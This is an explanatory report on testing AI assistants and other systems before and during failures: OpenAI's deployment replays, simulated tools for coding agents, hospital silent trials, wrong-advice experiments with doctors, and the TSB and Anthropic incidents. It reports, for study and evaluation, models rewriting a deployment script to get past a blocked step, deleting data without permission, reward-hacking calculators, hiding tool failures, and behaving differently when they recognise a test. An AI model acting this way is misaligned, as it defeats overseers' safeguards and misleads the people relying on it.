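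This scoring gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and three categories largely decided the result. The replay gained a lot on misreported tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and ended up with the worse average because of calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the better average. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader is less precise for that category, but registering a test in advance is meant to prevent dropping a category after seeing the results.

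The replay did much better where rates had moved. In eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, it came closer than the no-change forecast. That is encouraging, since a no-change forecast can never warn of a change. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a manager needs to know how often the predicted changes come true. Measured against GPT-5.2's live rates, the replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 predicted eight changes of at least 1.5×. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories and in the opposite direction in the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking).

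Some of these false alarms come from comparing a replay with live data. GPT-5.4's harassment rate was 36.5 in the replay, far below GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0. But GPT-5.2's rate was also too low in the replay, at 37.6, so comparing the two replays shows almost no change. The researchers compared replays with each other when they predicted the direction of change, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, does the same. The bank should likewise replay both its main and backup models, rather than compare the backup's replay with the main model's live record.

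Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. A company would have to act on forecasts made at this stage, but these did not significantly beat the forecast of no change (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the live results. The new forecasts beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but that result weakened to p = 0.047 after the team corrected mistakes in the figures for both comparisons. They disclose all this and do not treat the final figure as confirmation.

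OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of 1.5× across releases, so a true rate of 10 might appear as 15 or 6.7. Forecast and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others and mostly stay that way.

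### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the test environment differs from the live one, or because people now ask different things. The researchers separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. In this second replay, the model and the conversations match the live service, so any remaining gap must come from the environment (or from chance). The difference between the two replays shows the effect of the changed conversations. The two errors multiply:

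live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ second replay) × (second replay ÷ forecast)

For calculator hacking, the left side is about 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so the last factor is at most about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about 8.

Differences in the environment were also the main source of the other large errors. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they had generated the replayed answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. It makes sense that such a mismatch would cause larger errors than changes in the conversations. People's questions shift gradually from month to month, and a random sample averages over many of them, but a browser tool that works differently in the test can alter every answer that depends on it.

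The bank can run the same check before it injects any fault. It would replay last week's conversations through a test copy of its current assistant and compare the copy's error rates with those in its records. The check puts no customer at risk, but it covers only normal operation. If the copy quotes wrong fees three times as often as the live assistant did, the bank should repair the copy before drawing conclusions from a drill on it.

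Evidence since June 2026 comes from OpenAI's own releases rather than from independent replications. In July, OpenAI ran the same-model check on GPT-5.5 and found a typical environment error of 1.2× for banned content and 1.5× for dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for banned content, but not several of the others. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay so much. Improving a test setting in this way makes its past results less useful as a reason to trust it.

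### Simulated tools for coding agents

Unlike a chat reply, an agent's work cannot be replayed from text alone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request, including reading files, running programs and sending network requests. Each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment, and those systems have changed by the time of the replay.

If the researchers had connected the unreleased model to live systems, it might have leaked secrets or deleted data, which are the harms they were trying to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay in which a user had asked the model to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. When a safeguard blocked the deployment, the model rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again. Nothing reached production because the tools were simulated.

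In the simulated version, a second language model receives each tool call and writes the result that the tool would have returned. Left to invent results, it was easy to catch out. Williams and colleagues therefore gave it four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands
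- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up but change nothing

They tested this on a sample drawn from about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was shown a real and a simulated continuation of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

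A result near 50% shows that this judge could not tell simulated runs from real ones, but differences may still exist. The researchers had also spent eight rounds tuning both the simulator and the judge. When OpenAI later used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so it was right in about 58% of cases. The record of earlier calls also helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, because the record then contains no matching calls.

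The models' behaviour provides better evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, than its predecessor had shown. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

The simulator can also reproduce failures in the original record, such as a service that briefly stopped responding. The researchers wanted this because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The same feature could be used for fault injection, although they did not try this. The bank could replay a conversation in which a customer reports a stolen card, and instruct the simulator to return a timeout when the assistant tries to freeze the card. It could then see whether the assistant reports the failure, tries again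 or tells the customer that the card is frozen. A fixed stub could also produce the timeout, but a language model can keep later results consistent with it, for example by reporting that the card is still active if the assistant checks its status.

The bank would replay each conversation with and without the fault to measure its effect. OpenAI already runs a crude test of this type, giving a model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

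### Whether the model can recognise a replay

An AI model may behave differently in a drill if it recognises it as one, a problem that does not arise when testing a database. The assistant might admit to a failed card freeze because it identifies the exchange as a test of honesty, or act carelessly because it treats the customer as fictional. In either case, the bank would learn little about how the assistant behaves in live use.

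Conventional tests are easy to recognise. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can separate test prompts from real ones and correctly identify existing safety tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to sort tests from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

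The researchers also searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. They found references to being under evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims.

These figures are for ordinary chat and for GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. In a replay of 54,218 employee tasks, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in only 0.76% of the original traffic. The comparison is rough because several models had produced the original traffic. OpenAI's main finding was that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Test awareness probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI found a reduction of about 57% among tasks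 where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with simulated tools and reported that the model sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

Fault injection could make a model more likely to recognize a test. In a discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what prompts a model to mention being tested. One reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, and added that this happens in real use too. The bank should therefore compare how often the assistant mentions tests during a simulated outage with how often it did so during a real outage, rather than on an ordinary day.

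*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of testing, points out that a model with bad aims would not need to recognise tests. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real. A faithful replay would catch this if the evidence of reality was in the conversation, which the replay copies, but not if it came from something the simulator cannot supply, such as a payment that the model can confirm through an outside source. An average recognition rate of 5% gives no information about those rare cases.

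### Only one reply

The simulation stops after the new model's next reply. For a coding agent, that reply can include hundreds of tool calls, and the simulator answers each one, so the model can act on the results. As with mirrored traffic, no user responds to the new model's reply.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is a reason to skip extra turns when forecasting how often a new model misbehaves in ordinary chat. The old conversations already include people's reactions to the previous model, and if the new model answers most questions similarly, those reactions are close enough to use.

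OpenAI's replay does not show that users' reactions are unimportant when a service fails. In a failure exercise, the assistant's answer is deliberately very different from the recorded one, so the user's recorded reactions no longer fit. The preliminary experiments also depended on how well the extra turns imitated real users. OpenAI also uses longer simulated conversations to test how its models handle mental health and self-harm, because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange.

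### Rare failures, changed usage and private logs

A replay finds only behaviour that happens often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the bank's assistant answers 20 questions a second for ten hours a day, it handles 720,000 messages daily, so a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen three or four times a day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including a case.

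The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour is reasonably certain to appear that often only if its true rate is at least one in 35,000. They found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They also worked out that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common, so this is an easy test of the method.

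One remedy is to replay a larger share of the conversations where a failure would matter, then weight the results to reflect the actual mix of conversations. If 1% of the bank's conversations concern stolen cards, the bank could replay all of those and one in a hundred of the rest, counting each conversation from the second group a hundred times when it calculates the overall rate. This helps only with dangers the bank can already link to a type of conversation.

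Old conversations also become less representative as usage changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions at the same time. They now think the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay. For a failure exercise, however, these may be the wrong choice, because customers in an outage ask why their card has stopped working and whether their money is safe, and last week's records will contain few such questions. Records from a previous outage would be better, if the bank has kept them.

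Outsiders cannot see a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT data. Replaying WildChat conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors also usually lack the model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty and conduct categories was 3.1× instead of 2.5×, a difference that could be due to chance. The bank could replay its own customers' conversations, but if it rents the model from another company, it may have to judge the assistant's honesty without seeing that reasoning.

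## Hospital AI tested silently, and doctors given wrong AI advice

Doctors usually decide what to do with the output of a hospital's AI model, so a wrong answer harms a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Medical researchers can study this in two ways without putting patients at risk. In a silent trial, a model runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from staff. In a wrong-advice experiment, doctors work through prepared cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately false. The bank needs both kinds of evidence, because its call-centre staff may be looking up fees with the same assistant that is misleading customers.

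### The silent trial at SickKids

In a silent trial, a model receives a copy of live patient data, as in mirrored traffic, and clinicians make their decisions without seeing its output. Researchers can often check the model's predictions against what later happened to the patients, whereas OpenAI needed another model to grade its replayed answers.

Hospitals that skip this step may not notice that a model is poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which makes such a pattern hard to spot.

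*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of silent testing at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. The trial began in August 2020 and used a simple image classifier, by today's standards, to analyze ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In some children it clears up without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the scans for several years and may add a test that involves a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The researchers hoped to spare some children these tests by predicting early who would need surgery.

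The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the model's results from its original test to a second silent trial.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
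| Part of the original data, held back for testing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, adjusting for age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, also saved in the original image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, with a retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not. The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients were to blame. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of their obstructions were on the right. Adjusting for both made almost no difference. The team then looked at the image files. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the same cropping and other preparation had not removed the difference. When the researchers also saved the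 new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

Replaying the hospital's old records would have missed this fault because those records were JPEGs. OpenAI found a similar cause in its replays, where differences in the software did more damage than changes in what people asked. But a silent trial can also introduce such a fault if researchers export the images differently from how the finished tool would receive them.

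The model still raised many false alarms in the second trial, even though its AUROC had recovered to 0.91. Of 711 kidney scans, 75 showed an obstructed kidney. The model caught about 73 of these and wrongly flagged about 293 of the other 636, so only one flag in five was right. The researchers had chosen a cautious threshold because a missed obstruction is worse than an unnecessary test. A silent trial cannot show whether such a model spares children any tests, because that depends on how surgeons respond to a flag that is usually wrong.

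The small number of obstructed kidneys also limited what the team could learn about particular groups. The model caught every obstruction in girls, but there were only six.

Besides being safer, keeping the predictions secret makes a model's accuracy easier to measure, although this open loop is a serious weakness when engineers test for retries. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child went on to have surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated on some children because of them, and the model would have seemed more accurate than it was. Acting on predictions can also make a model seem less accurate. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that this kind of feedback can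 make a successful model appear to get worse.

### From accurate predictions to useful ones

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, and a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health* found large differences in how researchers run them and what they measure. Some teams used measures of little clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

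There is also little evidence about how staff behave once a model is in use. El Arab and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of medical AI after its development and found only 18 that met their criteria. Only a few of those followed a model in live use, and one of these few recorded a probable case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that a silent trial can measure a model's accuracy at a particular hospital and in different groups of patients, and the number of alerts it would produce. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that a silent trial can show whether the data arrive reliably and whether delays would make the model impractical. Researchers have to let doctors see the output to find out whether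 it changes what they do.

Doctors may not benefit even from a very accurate model. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, which is the only one of these results that a silent trial would have measured.

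Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, has compared live and silent use of its AI Consult software, which checks clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. One group of clinicians saw the alerts, while the software recorded them silently for another group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that in the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who did not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so a silent run alone would have given managers good reason to expect success.

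Penda then sent clinicians their individual rates of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues, and arranged weekly coaching. Managers also discussed cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. The share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Part of the drop may be a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching, but Penda made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

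This kind of observation could distort a failure exercise. Clinicians who know their managers count unresolved alerts have a reason to act on all of them, including false ones. The count would then fall while automation bias got worse. A hospital would need to include some wrong alerts to see whether clinicians were using good judgement or just following the system.

### Fault injection with real people and no real patients

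In a wrong-advice experiment, the fault is false advice that researchers give a doctor just before the doctor makes a decision. The researchers know the right answer to each case, so they can count how often the advice misleads people. Mirrored traffic cannot provide this test for the bank's wrong £5 fee.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early example. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

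The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time after bad advice.

A randomised trial in 2025 used a real language model and let doctors decide whether to consult it. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could also use ordinary reference materials. Half the physicians received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted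 serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Examiners scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the study had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the result does not show that the course was useless.

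Neither experiment included a group without AI advice, so the harm from bad advice is hard to measure. On the altered cases, physicians both received bad advice and lost good advice, and the gap combines the two effects. A manager deciding whether to switch off a faulty assistant needs to separate them. The bank should therefore give one group of staff correct answers, another wrong answers and a third none. If the staff with wrong answers do worse than those with none, switching off the assistant would help.

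A smaller eye-tracking study described by Sánchez did include unassisted work. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the system failed to mark, they found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Anyone planning an exercise should therefore include missing warnings as well as false statements.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. So removing the AI label from an answer would probably not protect the bank's staff.

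### Why the choice of errors matters

Doctors can reject some AI mistakes much more easily than others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with an assistant that cites medical sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations and could change their own answer. The researchers used the assistant's own errors rather than inserting any.

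The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favourably. The comparison still suggests that the result of a wrong-advice experiment depends heavily on which errors its designers choose. If the bank's organisers write an obviously odd fee with no source, staff will probably catch it, but many more may repeat a false fee that comes with a link to what seems to be the right page.

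This is a reason to run the silent trial first. Researchers can collect the mistakes that the model actually makes and use those in the experiment, in the same proportions. They can then combine the results:

harmful decisions = model's error rate × share of those errors that turn a right decision into a wrong one

Suppose, with invented figures, that mirrored questions show the bank's backup model giving a wrong fee in 2% of answers. In an exercise with prepared calls, 30% of those errors lead staff to repeat the wrong fee when they would otherwise have given the right one. The backup would then cause about six wrong answers in every thousand calls. This assumes staff are as likely to repeat a rare error on an ordinary day as they were in the exercise.

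### How far the results carry to a ward

The error rate is the clearest difference between these experiments and ordinary practice. The suggestions were false for 30% of the main set of mammograms and for half of the cases given to the affected physicians in Pakistan. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without an AI model that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%.

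The pathologists' answer matched the model's mistake in 93 of those 120 readings, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The 93 matches therefore overstate automation bias. Only 12 answers changed from right to wrong, or about two in every thousand assisted readings. If the model had been wrong 30% of the time and the pathologists had reacted in the same way, the figure would have been 30 in every thousand.

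Although the errors were rare, the pathologists were still susceptible to them. They had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases (120 − 81), so at least 31% of their right answers (12 in 39) became wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned 17 of 48 right answers, or 35%. The tasks differ, the numbers are small, and some pathologists might have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. Even so, a hospital should not assume that staff will reject most of a model's mistakes merely because it makes few of them.

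People may be worse at catching mistakes when mistakes are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, in which half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. If the same applies to AI errors, an experiment that includes many of them will make staff seem more watchful than they are.

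Sánchez rightly criticises the mammography experiment as a guide to routine screening, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. But a high error rate is realistic in a failure exercise, which is about a system that has stopped working properly. The SickKids model, for example, was wrong about every unobstructed kidney after a change in file format. Doctors would probably notice a tool that gives the same answer for every child, but one that is wrong about a third of the time after months of good service could mislead them for longer. The mammography experiment used only ten correct suggestions to imitate those months of good service.

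The test setting could bias the results in either direction. Doctors may take less care when no patient can come to harm, which would exaggerate the problem. But the physicians in the trial in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case and nobody else to look after, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, lists time pressure, interruptions and incomplete information as reasons why tests outside the clinic can overestimate a system's reliability. A busy doctor may have no time to check a plausible answer, or to ask the AI at all.

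The way researchers measure reliance can also change it. To count how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, they need to know the doctor's answer without the advice. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors for an answer before showing them the AI's, but doctors who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to abandon it than those who see the AI's answer first. The lung study avoided this by having pathologists read cases with and without AI in separate periods.

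Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than recording how they use it, but less informative. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper describes a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI of any quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A hospital or bank therefore needs to test its own staff on their own work and record what they do. At SickKids, the clinical team expected the model to help and 68% of the 44 families surveyed supported using AI, but neither finding could predict how surgeons would use the model's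 flags.

Prepared cases also remove the staff's influence on what the model receives. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment where 20 operators used an AI ultrasound tool to scan the same five patients. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. These percentages are rough because there were only five patients, but the angle of view and the pressure on the probe can alter the image. A silent trial includes this variation, which an experiment loses if it gives every doctor identical images.

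### Faults slipped into real work, and tools taken away

The method of Evans and colleagues suggests a test between the two designs. A hospital could add invented patients to the normal queue and attach false AI advice to some of them. Staff would read these cases under ordinary pressure, and the errors could be as rare as real ones. No real patient would receive the false advice, as long as the organisers intercepted any resulting appointments or prescriptions. The bank could do the same with test callers who ask about fees. Staff should probably know that such tests happen but not when, so that they can agree to take part without being on guard for a particular case.

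This is slow when errors are rare. If only 2% of AI-assisted cases contain false advice, staff must handle 2,500 AI-assisted cases for the organisers to see 50 responses to it. The invented cases also take up staff time that real patients need.

Silent trials and wrong-advice experiments do not show how people cope when they lose a tool they have come to depend on. In a silent trial they have never used the tool, and in an experiment they have usually had it for only an hour or two. The closest evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced a system that points out possible growths. The share of these unassisted procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors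 were experienced. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the patients or the season may explain some of the fall, but a loss of vigilance is plausible.

A hospital could investigate this directly by switching the system off for a day, but that would be a live exercise and would probably deprive some patients of the tool's benefit. In two randomised trials, similar systems raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains apply, doctors in a drill covering 100 patients would miss adenomas in roughly 9 to 14 people who would otherwise have had one found. The hospital could reduce this harm by recording the procedures and having a second doctor check the recordings with the AI system afterwards, though some patients would then need another colonoscopy.

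## Faults that passed pre-release testing at TSB, Anthropic and OpenAI

When a serious fault gets through testing, engineers can work out what the test system would have needed to expose it. Outsiders seldom can, because companies publish so little about their tests. TSB, a British bank, is an exception. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then could not log in. The bank commissioned a 262-page report from the law firm Slaughter and May, and two regulators published their own findings when they fined it in 2022. The platform was not an AI system, but a bank that builds a staging replica of its AI assistant has to make many of the same decisions.

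### TSB's load test on one data centre

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and rented its systems from Lloyds, its former owner. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had its own platform, and Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built a British version. TSB moved most of its business to it over the weekend of 20–22 April. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) reports that customers tried to log in about 900,000 times the following Monday. Only about 10% of attempts succeeded on the website, while the success rate on the mobile app rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. Of attempted payments, 48% failed on the app and 59% on the website.

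The platform ran in two data centres that served customers at the same time, an arrangement called active-active. A global load balancer assigned each customer to one of them. A login program in that centre checked the customer's password and issued a digital token as proof. The customer's later requests should have stayed in the same centre, but requests to the login program went back through the global load balancer, which sometimes sent them to the other centre, where the customer had no session. The customer then saw a message such as "your session has expired". Engineers had also wrongly set up the login programs in the two centres as a single cluster, which made the problem worse.

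A quick check can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of requests go to the wrong centre and a payment takes six requests. A tester who sends one request will usually see it succeed, but only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of payments will go through.

TSB had planned a load test that would probably have exposed the fault. Its contract with SABIS provided for a separate copy of the platform for such tests, but that copy was never ready. TSB also had a simplified copy, but it was mostly in use for rehearsals of the data transfer. The bank therefore ran most of its load tests on the production platform, where the cash machines, the public website and the mortgage service were already live. On 28 February 2018, TSB decided to test both data centres together, although this would have put the cash machines out of action for three or four hours. It later accepted a counter-proposal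 from SABIS to test one centre and leave the live services running on the other.

TSB reasoned that if one centre could carry the full load, two would carry it easily, and the final test report predicted that the system would perform better live than in the test. This was a reasonable argument about capacity, but with only one centre in use, the load balancer could not send a customer to the wrong one. The test therefore could not expose the fault, however many customers it simulated. In most other respects the test setting closely matched live service, since it used the real machines and software.

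TSB was also reassured that the cash machines and the public website were already running in both centres, although there had been several incidents with the services it moved early. Those services were technically simpler than the ones still to be moved, and the public website did not require a login.

The FCA concluded that a test on both centres would probably have found the fault. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, is more cautious and describes only a lost opportunity to find some of the configuration errors. TSB (2019) put more weight on its suppliers' work, pointing out that the two centres' settings differed in some areas although the specification required them to be identical.

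The PRA's wording is probably safer, because the platform had other problems too. Part of it used so much memory that TSB restricted new logins to the website to protect the mobile app, so the load balancer cannot explain all of that 10% success rate. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May counted 4,424 open defects when the platform went live. TSB's own count was almost the same, but the bank considered only 98 of them relevant to the migration.

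TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid customers £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal until December. The two regulators fined it £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, and Tech Monitor puts the total cost to the bank at £366 million.

In hindsight, the test would have been well worth a few hours without cash machines. TSB had to decide without knowing that the fault existed, so a fairer calculation uses the odds as they might have looked in February. Suppose managers had put the chance of a serious mismatch between the centres at 5% and the chance that the test would reveal it at 80%. If this fault caused a tenth of the eventual cost, or £36.6 million, the test was worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £36.6 million, or about £1.5 million. A four-hour interruption in the middle of the night, with a warning to customers, would probably have cost less than that, which makes the case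 for the test good but not overwhelming.

TSB never did this calculation, because its technical staff saw the change as purely technical and did not report it upwards. The 65-page final test report mentioned that the load test had used one centre, but did not name any risk. Senior managers relied on a two-page summary that did not flag the point. They received it at 5:19 p.m. the day before the board met to approve the migration. Anyone who tests on a partial copy should therefore state what the copy lacked at the top of the results, where the people who act on them will see it.

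### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

The faults at Anthropic were harder for customers to notice than the failure at TSB. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the service otherwise seemed to work. Anthropic explained them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

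The earliest fault began on 5 August, when a small share of ordinary requests went by mistake to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused another fault. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among the more probable ones. The faulty servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error.

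Anthropic also changed how its servers select tokens, which exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The servers were supposed to find the most probable tokens but sometimes left out the top one. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran alongside it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3 to the affected models.

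Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* reports that the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who tested Claude through Amazon would have learned very little about its behaviour on Anthropic's own service, where the peak was almost 90 times higher.

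Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but they did not show the drop in quality that users were describing. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a faulty line of code and then fixes it, a test that grades only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw the mistake.

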